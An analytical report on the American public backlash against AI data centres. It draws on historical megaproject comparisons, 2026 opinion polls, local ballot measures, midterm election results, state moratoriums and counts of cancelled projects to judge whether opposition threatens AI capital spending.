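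Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that Flyvbjerg measures cost overruns from early estimates, before the design is settled, and that overruns measured from the signing of the main contract are much smaller. They also pointed out that his projects were not a random sample, and rejected his suggested explanation that planners often lie about costs. Flyvbjerg replied that the early estimate is the right one to test because governments commit themselves on the basis of it. The early estimate does seem right for judging a decision to build, but less suitable for judging the builders' performance.

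Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed in 2013 that cost overruns can result from selection alone, without any dishonesty. If forecasters make errors in both directions, governments will tend to choose the projects whose costs the forecasters underestimated, because those look like the best value.

The 2002 sample is of limited use for forecasting backlash because it contained only completed projects, so it can't show how often an overrun leads to cancellation. Overruns are also too common to help much in predicting which projects governments will abandon.

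### The cases side by side

The table covers the cases discussed so far. The Interstate programme's cost growth includes a lot of general inflation.

| Case | Payer | Local harm | Foreign rival | Cost growth | Accident | Veto point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Taxpayers | Little | Soviet Union | Small, from a padded estimate | Fire killed three in 1967 | Yearly vote in Congress | Reached the Moon; last three planned landings cancelled |
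| Super Collider | Taxpayers | Nearly 200 homes bought | CERN | Doubled | None | Yearly vote in Congress | Cancelled in 1993 |
| Space station | Taxpayers | Little | Soviet Union, at first | More than quadrupled before redesign | None before the votes | Yearly vote in Congress | Survived by one vote |
| Nuclear power | Ratepayers, shareholders, taxpayers | Accident risk near plants | None that mattered much | More than doubled in the 1970s | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Federal licence, courts, states, evacuation plans | Orders stopped for decades; existing plants kept running |
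| Supersonic airliner | Mostly taxpayers | Sonic booms | Concorde | Public share rose from $750 million to about $1.3 billion | None | Yearly vote in Congress | Cancelled in 1971 |
| Urban freeways | Fuel taxpayers | Homes demolished, noise | None | More than quadrupled | None that mattered | Cities, governors, courts | Many city routes cancelled; most of the network built |
| British railways, 1840s | Shareholders | Land and homes taken | None | Common | Several fatal ones | Act of Parliament for each line | Share prices collapsed; network tripled |
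| American railways | Investors, public land grants | High charges on captive customers | None | Common | Many fatal ones | State and federal price rules | Regulation; building continued |

Congress stopped the collider and the airliner by refusing to renew their funding. When a programme had many sites and did not depend on a single yearly vote, opponents blocked some sites or changed the terms, but most of what was already built survived. Weak demand or a lack of capital did more than public anger to stop construction in the privately financed cases. Competition with a foreign rival helped Apollo but did not save the collider or the airliner. Costs grew in nearly every case, including the projects that survived.

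AI has private investors like the railways, and many local sites like nuclear power and the freeways. If AI follows the pattern of these projects, a backlash is more likely to make companies lose some sites and face stricter rules on prices than to end the build-out. But the evidence is weak, because it's easy to find a pattern that fits with eight cases and seven columns, and because the space station had much the same veto point as the collider but a different outcome.

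The base rate also depends on what counts as a defeat. Congress cancelled two of the eight projects outright, or 25%. Counting nuclear power as a defeat raises the rate to 38%, and adding the freeways raises it to 50%. Even if these were a random sample, two cancellations out of eight would be consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 65%.

These projects are not a random sample, because people remember them for their triumphs or failures. Thousands of pipelines, dams and power stations opened with little dispute, and companies dropped other plans before any outsider had heard of them. The cases aren't independent either. The same House members voted on the collider and the space station in the same year, and the environmental movement of the early 1970s strengthened the opponents of reactors, freeways and the supersonic airliner.

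## What do polls say about AI and data centres?

In 2026 polls, opposition to local data centres grew by two or three percentage points a month, while opinions of AI itself changed much less. Similarly, Americans turned against local nuclear plants before they turned against nuclear power in general.

### How fast opposition grew

Heatmap, a climate news outlet, has asked registered voters the same question four times about a data centre near where they live. Opposition rose from 42% in August 2025 to 51% in February 2026 and 71% in May. It reached 75% in August 2026, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Embold Research, which runs the poll, reached 2,045 voters by text message for that round. Common Dreams reports that 61% were strongly opposed.

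Three other polls show the same movement:

- The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center asked adults about "the construction of new data centers in your area". Opposition rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July, as Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports. The samples were 1,330 and 1,320.
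- POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) asks about data centres within three miles of people's homes. In January 28% opposed them, and in October 50% did.
- Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) goes back furthest. In March 2025, registered voters supported building data centres in their local area by 51% to 26%. By April 2026, 65% of a sample of 2,702 opposed it.

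| Poll | First reading | Latest reading | Average rise per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | 26%, March 2025 | 65%, April 2026 | 3.0 points |
| Heatmap | 42%, August 2025 | 75%, August 2026 | 2.8 points |
| Annenberg | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 | 3.0 points |
| POLITICO | 28%, January 2026 | 50%, October 2026 | 2.4 points |

The four polls give different figures for how many people oppose data centres, but they show the number growing at nearly the same rate. The trend is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one pollster's method.

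The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the best evidence, because the center mostly interviewed the same people twice. Opposition rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9 to 16) among the 1,241 people who took part in both waves, so a change in who answered the survey can't explain the rise. All of the net rise was in strong opposition, which went from 31% to 44%, while the share who were somewhat opposed fell from 18% to 16%.

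However, many people changed their answers between the waves. The correlation between a person's first and second answers was 0.55 for data centres and 0.64 for the expected effect of AI on the country. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Views of data centres are strong but fairly new, and may be easier to change than the word "strongly" implies.

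Opposition can't keep rising by three points a month, because Heatmap's figure would pass 100% in the spring of 2027. The rise may already be slowing, since opposition in Heatmap's poll grew by 20 points between February and May but by only four in the next three months. However, POLITICO's October reading was its highest so far.

Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll, calls this the fastest change he has seen in 15 years of polling Wisconsin. In Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*, he attributes it to data centres having very active opponents in the state and no visible defenders. Mike Greenfield, who heads Embold Research, thinks the change is mostly due to energy costs. Heatmap's data offer some support for his explanation. The share of voters who blamed data centres for rising electricity prices grew from 28% to 53% in nine months,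 according to Thubron's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes*.

### Why the levels differ

Heatmap's 75% comes from a poll taken on August 8–13, 2026. On almost exactly the same dates, the polling firm Public First found that only 46% of 2,007 adults opposed new data centres in their communities. Public First ran its poll with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants more data centres built (ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026)).

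Much of the disagreement between polls comes from how easily respondents can take no side. In March 2026, Gallup asked about "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" and offered four answers, none of them neutral. Of the respondents, 48% were strongly opposed, 23% somewhat opposed, 20% somewhat in favour and 7% strongly in favour (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). That leaves about 2% without an opinion. In the same weeks, 30% of Annenberg's respondents said they neither supported nor opposed new data centres.

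The last column of this table excludes respondents who took no side. The table includes a May survey by the consultancy Milltown Partners, described in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*.

| Poll in 2026 | Oppose | Support | Opposed, among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Annenberg, February–March | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Change Research, April | 65% | 25–26% | about 72% |
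| Heatmap, May | 71% | 21% | 77% |
| Milltown, May | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| Annenberg, June–July | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| Public First, August | 46% | 26% | 64% |

On this measure, the 22-point gap between Gallup and Annenberg in March almost disappears, and Change Research's result is similar to both. Headlines that seven in ten Americans opposed a local data centre in the spring were therefore about right for people with a view, but nearly a third of the country may not have had one.

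Opposition also rises when the proposed site is closer to home. In April, Change Research found that 53% of respondents opposed building data centres nationally, 65% opposed building them locally and 73 to 74% opposed building them on property near their own homes. This makes POLITICO's results harder to understand. POLITICO asked about the three miles around someone's home, which should produce more opposition than asking about "your area", yet the 28% it found opposed in January was far below the figure in every other poll that winter.

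Milltown's result is the hardest to reconcile with the other polls. It surveyed 6,872 registered voters in the same month that Heatmap surveyed registered voters, but found less than half as much opposition. Milltown recruited from online panels and oversampled five states with data centre projects. It also advises leading AI labs. None of this proves that the figure is wrong, but a forecaster should give it less weight than the polls that agree with one another.

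Comparing one pollster's early number with another's later one can produce a false trend. In June 2026, the University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked more than 3,200 adults almost the same question as Gallup and found about 65% opposed (National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026)). Comparing this with Gallup's earlier 71% would suggest that opposition fell during the spring, but every repeated poll shows it rising. Thubron reports that Gallup's figure was up from 47% in late 2025, but this can't be right, because Gallup first asked about data centres in March 2026.

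### Opinion of AI barely moved

Annenberg asked the same people about AI in general. The share who expected its effect on the United States over the next ten years to be negative went from 42% in the first wave to 39% in the second, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%. Neither change was statistically significant, whereas opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points over the same four months.

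Other pollsters have also found that general opinion of AI is fairly steady, though negative. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Only 9% were more excited in the latest survey of 3,488 people.

The best evidence against a flat trend comes from an annual survey by Bentley University and Gallup. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The figure had been 40% in 2023, so the rise reversed most of an earlier fall. Among adults under 30, though, it rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Opinion of AI has probably worsened somewhat over the past year, particularly among the young, but by much less than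 Heatmap's 33 points.

People are also uneasy about how quickly AI is developing. In February 2026, 63% thought it was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% thought it was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC reached a similar conclusion in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026).

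Medical research is the only one of the 13 areas of life in Annenberg's surveys where more people expect AI to help (57%) than to do harm (16%). More expect harm than help in all the others, including jobs (58% to 12%) and personal privacy (69% to 6%).

Wlezien's thermostatic model predicts roughly this pattern during a construction boom, including steady demand for regulation while the government regulates little. But the model assumes that people notice the construction, and most opponents seem to have learned about it from the news.

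### Is the opposition about the building or about AI?

People who oppose data centres mostly give reasons that concern the facilities themselves rather than AI. When Gallup asked opponents an open-ended question about their reasons in April, half mentioned the resources that data centres use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth were worried about local quality of life, and a similar share about higher bills or other economic costs. Most of the remaining reasons were objections to AI itself. In the University of Virginia's June survey, opponents used the words "water", "resources" and "environment" most often.

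People don't always give their real reasons for opposing data centres. Someone who dislikes AI for other reasons may have picked up the water argument because opponents use it most, and because it is easier to raise at a county hearing than a general unease about the future. Comparing data centres with other buildings is a better test, because it shows whether they are unpopular for the same reasons any large facility would be.

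The University of Virginia's National Security Institute ran a randomised experiment comparing opinions of data centres, distribution warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. Random assignment makes the groups judging each facility similar on average, so differences in their answers should come from the facility. According to the institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people judged warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills on each facility's own advantages and drawbacks, but their answers about data centres were in effect judgements of the AI industry. The *Monitor* gives no percentages for this finding, so it is hard to tell how strong the effect was.

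Public First's August poll offers firmer numbers. It asked about ten kinds of local development, and data centres came last:

| Development in your community | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| New housing | 58% | 15% |
| Solar farm | 47% | 22% |
| Warehouse | 44% | 23% |
| Power plant or electric infrastructure | 35% | 33% |
| Data centre | 26% | 46% |

A warehouse is also a large, plain building with few visitors, though it brings more lorries and uses far less electricity. Net support for a warehouse was 41 points higher than for a data centre. Gallup's respondents even preferred a nuclear plant, which 53% opposed in March, while 71% opposed a data centre. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never gone above 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

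An earlier comparison by Harvard's Salata Institute was more favourable to the industry. It scored attitudes from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), and data centres averaged 0.51, compared with 0.37 for petrochemical plants, 0.57 for car factories and 0.61 for warehouses. An average near the middle doesn't show that most people were neutral, because an evenly divided public could produce the same score.

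Public First then asked whether America should build more data centres, varying their stated purpose. When the purpose was online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42% were in favour and 24% against, compared with 31% and 33% when it was training AI models. The cables, cooling systems and power demand could be much the same in both cases, so the 20-point drop in net support suggests that people object partly to AI itself. Even an office for a new AI laboratory was less popular than a data centre for banking.

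Change Research found a much smaller effect. In April it described data centres to some voters as powering technologies such as AI, and to others as storing information and processing data. National opposition was 55% when the question mentioned AI and 51% when it didn't, and answers about local building barely differed. The two results are compatible if most people now assume a new data centre is for AI. Leaving out "AI" would then change little, but naming another purpose would reassure them.

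Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that people who think AI is bad for society are much more opposed to data centres. Some people are pessimistic about every kind of development, but the gap between them and everyone else is far wider for data centres.

Annenberg's figures suggest that dislike of AI is not the main source of opposition to data centres. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet the two groups opposed a local data centre at similar rates, 64% and 60% respectively.

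Both explanations are probably right about different things. Opinion of AI helps to explain why data centres are less popular than warehouses, but it was already negative in early 2026, so it can't by itself explain why opposition grew so quickly afterwards. Higher bills and news about water use are more likely explanations for that growth. People who already disliked AI may also have begun to see opposing data centres as a way to do something about it. If so, the correlation between attitudes to AI and to data centres should have risen from one wave of Annenberg's survey to the next, which researchers could test with its panel data.

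### Most opponents don't have one nearby

Only 8% of the data centre opponents in Milltown's survey knew of one near their home. Fortune (2026) reports this as the share who live near one, but people can live near a data centre without knowing it. To judge whether proximity matters, we would also need the share of supporters who know of one nearby. If that were also 8%, it would suggest that proximity makes no difference, while 2% would suggest that it matters a good deal.

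A Pew survey in April, which Axios cites, found that living near an existing or planned data centre had little effect on people's views. Gallup similarly found no meaningful difference in opposition between cities, suburbs and the countryside. Opposition varied modestly by region, from 63% in the West to 76% in the Midwest.

Living near data centres doesn't seem to make people like them, however. In Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster, 69% of voters said in 2023 that they would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community. The Spokesman-Review reports that this share has since fallen nearly to the 33% that a nuclear plant got in a 2023 national poll. Opinion also fell in places without data centres, so the decline in Virginia may have little to do with living near them.

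A company could avoid most opposition by building in remote places or expanding existing sites if that opposition came mainly from neighbours. But if people have formed their views from national news, many residents will already be against a project when the developer first arrives. The issue-attention cycle would then also differ from that of older local disputes, because it would not start over with each new set of neighbours.

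### Polls on the spending itself

In the 1960s, pollsters regularly asked Americans whether the Moon landing was worth the cost. Pollsters today seldom ask a similar question about AI, perhaps because companies are paying for most of it.

The closest poll to a direct test of support for frontier AI spending is a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46.5% supported federal funding for AI research and 32% opposed it, while 52% supported industry funding and 24% opposed it. Respondents had first read a description of AI that mentioned medical research and self-driving cars, and the question did not specify an amount. Polls about the Apollo programme suggest that naming a large sum would have lowered support.

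In the same survey, 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported federal funding for AI research, and Democrats were also slightly more supportive of industry funding. Yet Democrats are the most opposed to data centres. Many of them apparently distinguish between paying for research and building large computing sites, though opinion may have changed since October 2025.

Voters are more doubtful when government money goes to companies. In *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, Harbath describes them as deeply sceptical of multi-billion-dollar federal contracts for AI, although more than half use an AI tool every week.

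None of these questions measures support for the four largest companies' capital spending. Opposition to local data centres is an imperfect substitute, because a person can oppose one nearby and be content for Microsoft to build it in another state. Change Research's question is better because it asks about building data centres across the United States. Support fell from 65% in March 2025 to 45% in December and 36% in April 2026, while opposition rose from 14% to 53%. The public has therefore turned against the national build-out as well as local projects.

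### How much people care

Each month, Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words (Gallup, 2026). In the autumn of 2026, 1% gave an answer that Gallup classed as the advancement of computers or technology, while 26% named the government and 17% named inflation, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

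That category covers more than AI, but it probably still understates concern about AI. Someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill may well answer "inflation", and someone who expects to lose a job to AI may answer "the economy". Even so, a national problem that almost nobody names unprompted has low salience by ordinary standards. In POLITICO's October poll, 46% of respondents didn't know where their own House candidate stood on data centres.

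The data centre question is hypothetical for most people, which helps explain why opposition is strong but salience is low. They are saying how they would feel if a company proposed a site near them. Until that happens, they have little reason to think about it, whereas they pay for groceries every week. National salience is therefore a poor guide to how hard people will fight a particular project, though it better reflects how much pressure Congress feels.

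### Party differences

Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans now oppose local data centres, which is unusual for an environmental issue. The three groups differ more in how strongly they feel than in whether they are opposed.

| Measure, 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose a local data centre (Gallup, March) | 56% | 48% | 39% |
| Oppose one (Annenberg, February–March) | 57% | 51% | 39% |
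| Oppose one (Annenberg, June–July) | 69% | 53% | 54% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, June–July) | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May–June) | 71% | 59% | 66% |

Pollsters disagree about whether the parties are moving apart. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reports that opposition grew much faster among Democrats than among Republicans in the first half of 2026. Annenberg found a slightly larger rise among Republicans, 15 points compared with 12 among Democrats. Annenberg's samples included about 500 to 650 people from each party, which gives each figure a margin of error of five or six points, so the three-point difference is too small to distinguish from sampling error. The gap in the POLITICO poll may also be temporary, if it arose because Democrats took up the issue first.

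People increasingly associate the two parties with opposite positions. In October, nearly half of POLITICO's respondents named Republicans as the party most eager to build data centres, up from 38% in January, and 44% named Democrats as the party that would stop them. Voters often adopt their party's position once they know it. If that happens here, Republican opposition could level off or fall while Democratic opposition hardens. Heatmap's August poll showed little sign of this, with opponents outnumbering supporters by 43 points among Republicans, 65 among independents and 75 among Democrats.

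### Other countries

Americans were the least supportive of more AI data centres among 15 large countries that Public First surveyed in 2026. In the United States, 26% wanted more of them, compared with about 30% in Britain, Germany and France, 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans Really Don’t Want New AI Data Centers, Poll Suggests*. Public First calls strong opposition a uniquely American phenomenon and attributes much of it to Democrats. But US support is only about four points below western Europe's, so the United States must differ mainly in how many people are actively opposed rather than undecided.

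Britain is a useful comparison because its people are also uneasy about AI. In Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), 62% of Britons said that products using AI made them nervous and 29% said they were excited, compared with averages of 50% and 51% across 32 countries. The United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand are in the same anxious group. Yet a YouGov poll for Cavendish Consulting found that 56% of Britons supported data centres in their local area. That is hard to reconcile with Public First's 30%, though some of the gap is probably because one poll asked about data centres and the other about AI data centres.

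If the British figure is roughly right, anxiety about AI is not enough to turn people against data centres. Something else has to link that anxiety to data centres, such as rising electricity bills, a large number of visible projects or politicians who campaign on the issue. The United States had all of these in 2026. Opinion in other countries may turn the same way as they build more.

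## Has opposition changed votes, permits or spending?

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures about data centres. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes, according to the live tracker in *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). Opponents have also won some permit decisions, but so far they have had no visible effect on total spending.

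### The local ballots

Ohio held 21 of the votes, including four in the city of Wilmington. The council there rezoned about 546 acres for data centres in February, and residents gathered enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. About 80% of voters chose to overturn each one, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. In Ashville, a similar majority threw out the village's agreement with the developer EdgeConneX for two data centres and a gas plant. Larger places voted the same way, including Morgan County, Illinois, where 88% backed restrictions.

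| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on having data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause (all in Maine) | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| General planning procedure | 5 | 51% |
| Bond required before a tax break | 1 | 87% |

Restriction lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of the 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing before the approval of large industrial projects. The rule did not mention data centres. Support for restriction averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine that did not. Without Harwood, the second average rises to about 69%, and the gap shrinks from 12 points to seven.

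Some of the remaining gap may reflect differences between the towns rather than the wording, since each town voted only on its own version. But a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, which Lundry also cites, shows the same pattern as Change Research's poll. Voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town.

News outlets reported slightly different totals. CNBC counted 41 measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that restriction won 40 of those, while Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports 39. The compilers may have disagreed about whether to count Wilmington once or four times, and whether to include measures that never mention data centres. Restriction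 won at least 95% of the votes on any of these counts.

These towns are not typical of the country. Residents often forced the votes themselves, presumably where they expected to win, and the 260,000 votes cast are less than 0.3% of a midterm electorate of more than 100 million. But national surveys of voters found similar levels of opposition. NBC and CBS exit polls each found 76% opposed to a data centre in their community, and the Associated Press (AP) found about three quarters. Heatmap's 75% from August therefore looks more realistic for people who vote than Public First's 46%.

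The November results continued a pattern from earlier in the year. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to require public approval for the kind of large tax-financing districts that data centres use, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). By August 11, voters had decided four local measures and favoured tighter limits in all of them, according to Ballotpedia (2026).

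Few of the November votes stopped a project that a company was still trying to build. Ten were advisory. Only six concerned a specific project, and four of those were about an abandoned project in Wilmington. The bans and size limits may matter more over time, because they rule out sites before developers choose them.

### The statewide races

Several candidates who campaigned against data centres won statewide. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after running advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had reportedly warned in August that the issue was hurting him.

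In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott and became the first Democrat to win the office since 1990, according to an AP report in Scripps News, *Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeats Greg Abbott in historic Texas governor upset* (2026). *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that she had 56% in the election-night count, although summer polls had put Abbott six or seven points ahead.

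Democrats also took the governorships of Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), another AP report, notes that all three winners had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reports that all three promised moratoriums.

In Georgia, Democrats won a third seat on the five-member Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity rates, and took control of it for the first time since 1996. This result is less prominent but could affect companies' costs sooner. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) also reports that James Talarico, the new senator from Texas, wants to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres, which the research group Good Jobs First projects will cost nearly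 $3.3 billion. But that decision belongs to the Texas legislature, where a US senator has no vote.

Leading the Future, an industry-backed network of political committees whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars on races around the country. Ruddock thinks the money achieved little, and Chow (2026) also concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that such groups struggled to turn spending into victories.

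Democrats did well almost everywhere, however, and won both chambers of Congress. Many of these candidates would probably have won without mentioning data centres. A *Newsweek* analysis has the same problem. It found that the lawmakers who most strongly supported faster data centre construction were the most likely to lose their seats. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) presents this as a sign of public concern. But if most of those lawmakers were Republicans, they would have lost more often in 2026 whatever their position on data centres. A better test would compare Republicans who supported data centres with other Republicans in similar districts.

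However, Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The message may have failed, or candidates in difficult races may have been more likely to try it. Reason suggests that it may have stopped distinguishing Democrats once Republicans had turned against data centres too.

### Did the issue move votes?

Surveys taken around the election give answers from 3% to 57%, depending on the question.

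| Survey | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| NBC exit poll | They were a crucial factor | 23% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | about 25% |
| CBS exit poll | Data centres were a major factor | over half |
| NBC poll, October | AI data centres were the country's most important issue | 3% |
| TrueDot, October | Data centres were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |

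The news organisations' findings mostly agree. NBC and AP found nearly the same share of voters calling data centres a crucial issue, and NBC and CBS found similar shares calling them at least a major factor. But voters could call more than one issue a major factor. In NBC's exit poll, 90% said this of government corruption, 89% of the cost of living, 74% of the war in Iran and 73% of immigration enforcement. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were not the most crucial issue.

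The polling firm TrueDot tested how much question wording mattered in a survey of 1,952 registered voters. OpenAI, which has an interest in the results, paid for the survey. TrueDot split the sample in half at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Only 33% of this half reported any influence.

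With about 976 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points, so the 24-point gap must come almost entirely from the difference between the questions. OpenAI's sponsorship can't explain it, because OpenAI paid for both halves. The first question assumes the issue has some influence and asks how much, which encourages people to give it some credit, while the second lets them dismiss it. NBC's 56% may therefore overstate the issue's influence, though NBC worded its question differently.

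OpenAI's involvement is a better reason to doubt the finding that 3% named data centres as their top issue, ranking data centres 14th of 15. But NBC's own October poll also found 3%. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports on a Hart Research exit poll published by Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group on the other side of the debate. The poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. This means that more of those voters preferred the Democrats' position, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their vote.

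None of these surveys measures how many people changed their vote. A Democrat who dislikes data centres can truthfully call them a major factor in their vote and still vote as before. In the CBS exit poll, 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their own party.

Even 3% of voters could matter in a close race. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so Brown would have lost his five-point lead if about 2.5% of Ohio's voters had switched. Hinojosa's election-night share implies a lead of at least 12 points, so at least 6% of Texas voters would have had to switch to erase it. Data centres could conceivably have decided the Ohio Senate race, where both parties treated them as important, but it is hard to believe that they decided Texas by themselves.

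Opposition to data centres also overlapped with the larger issue of prices. Lundry calls 2026 an affordability election in which data centres were the part voters could see. Higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centres in TrueDot's survey, at 23%, compared with 15% for harms from AI. More people said their vote was affected by politicians not listening (28%) than by the facilities themselves (23%). The complaint about politicians concerns legitimacy, which a company can't address just by reducing noise from its cooling system.

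Politicians may act on the result whether or not data centres swung it. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) notes that candidates in several states had already blamed their losses on their support for unpopular projects. Campaigns later spent hundreds of millions of dollars on television ads that featured data centres, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). A state legislator who thinks Husted lost his seat over data centres has a reason to vote for a moratorium.

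### State moratoriums

On July 14, 2026, New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order pauses state permits for up to a year for new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity. During the pause, the state will study the environmental effects and consider making data centres pay more for their energy or supply their own (Brown, 2026, *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium*). The legislature had passed a broader moratorium in June, but Hochul's office said it needed more work.

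Large projects seeking grid connections in New York total more than 12 gigawatts, though not all of them are data centres. Companies have built their biggest sites elsewhere, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). The order therefore affected them much less than the same order would have in Texas or Virginia.

Maine nearly became the first state to pause new large data centres. In April 2026, its legislature approved an 18-month pause on those above 20 megawatts. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because lawmakers would not exempt a proposed project in Jay, a town that had struggled since its mill closed. The legislature failed to override the veto, but Maine ended its tax incentives for data centres and set up a council to recommend statewide rules. Mills's successor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause, so a similar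 bill would have a better chance in 2027.

By July, legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict new data centres, and New York's was the only statewide moratorium to take effect. Local governments moved faster. In *Before Breaking Ground*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reviewed 42 local ordinances and ballot measures, 33 of which had passed in 2026. FAS did not try to find every ordinance, so the figure is better evidence of how recent the rules are than of how common they are.

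State governments have had little time to respond to the election, because most of the winners take office in January. Hinojosa wants a moratorium until the Texas legislature meets that month to pass new protections. *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026) describes what her victory could mean for projects there. A new Texas governor normally takes office about a week after the session opens, so any pause before then depends on current officials. A lasting pause will probably need the legislature's agreement. Cities can act sooner, and by November 12 *Newsweek* reported that more of them were moving towards bans.

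### Counting cancelled projects

Heatmap counted at least 25 data centre projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. It counted at least 20 more, worth about $41 billion, in early 2026. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, also counts delayed projects. Its first count, covering May 2024 to March 2025, totalled $64 billion, with $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. Its next count, covering roughly three months, totalled $98 billion.

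Researchers use mainly local news, public records and developers' announcements to identify projects that met opposition and record what happened to them. These counts help track the trend, but they can overstate opposition's effect on construction in several ways.

Some cancelled projects move elsewhere, as Project Blue did. Others were speculative, or failed for commercial reasons after residents objected. The dollar values may cover ten years of construction and usually come from developers, who have reasons to announce the largest possible figure. Delayed projects are the weakest evidence, since a company may still build them in full.

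The counts miss other effects. A company that avoids a hostile county never files an application there, so there is no cancellation to record. Opposition can also make a surviving project more expensive, for example if the developer has to pay for its own power lines. The trend is also harder to interpret because journalists now report disputes they might have ignored in 2024.

### How much spending is affected?

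The $41 billion can't be compared directly with a year of capital spending, because companies would have spent it over several years. A rough upper estimate assumes that opponents block $41 billion of projects every quarter, that each project would have taken four years to build, and that none of them moves elsewhere:

- Projects blocked in a year: $41 billion × 4 = $164 billion
- Spending lost in each of the next four years: $164 billion ÷ 4 = $41 billion
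- Share of the four largest companies' 2026 spending: $41 billion ÷ $730 billion = 5.6%

If half of those projects moved elsewhere or would never have been built anyway, the loss would be 2.8%. Many of the cancelled projects also belong to companies outside the largest four, so the loss as a share of all AI spending is even lower.

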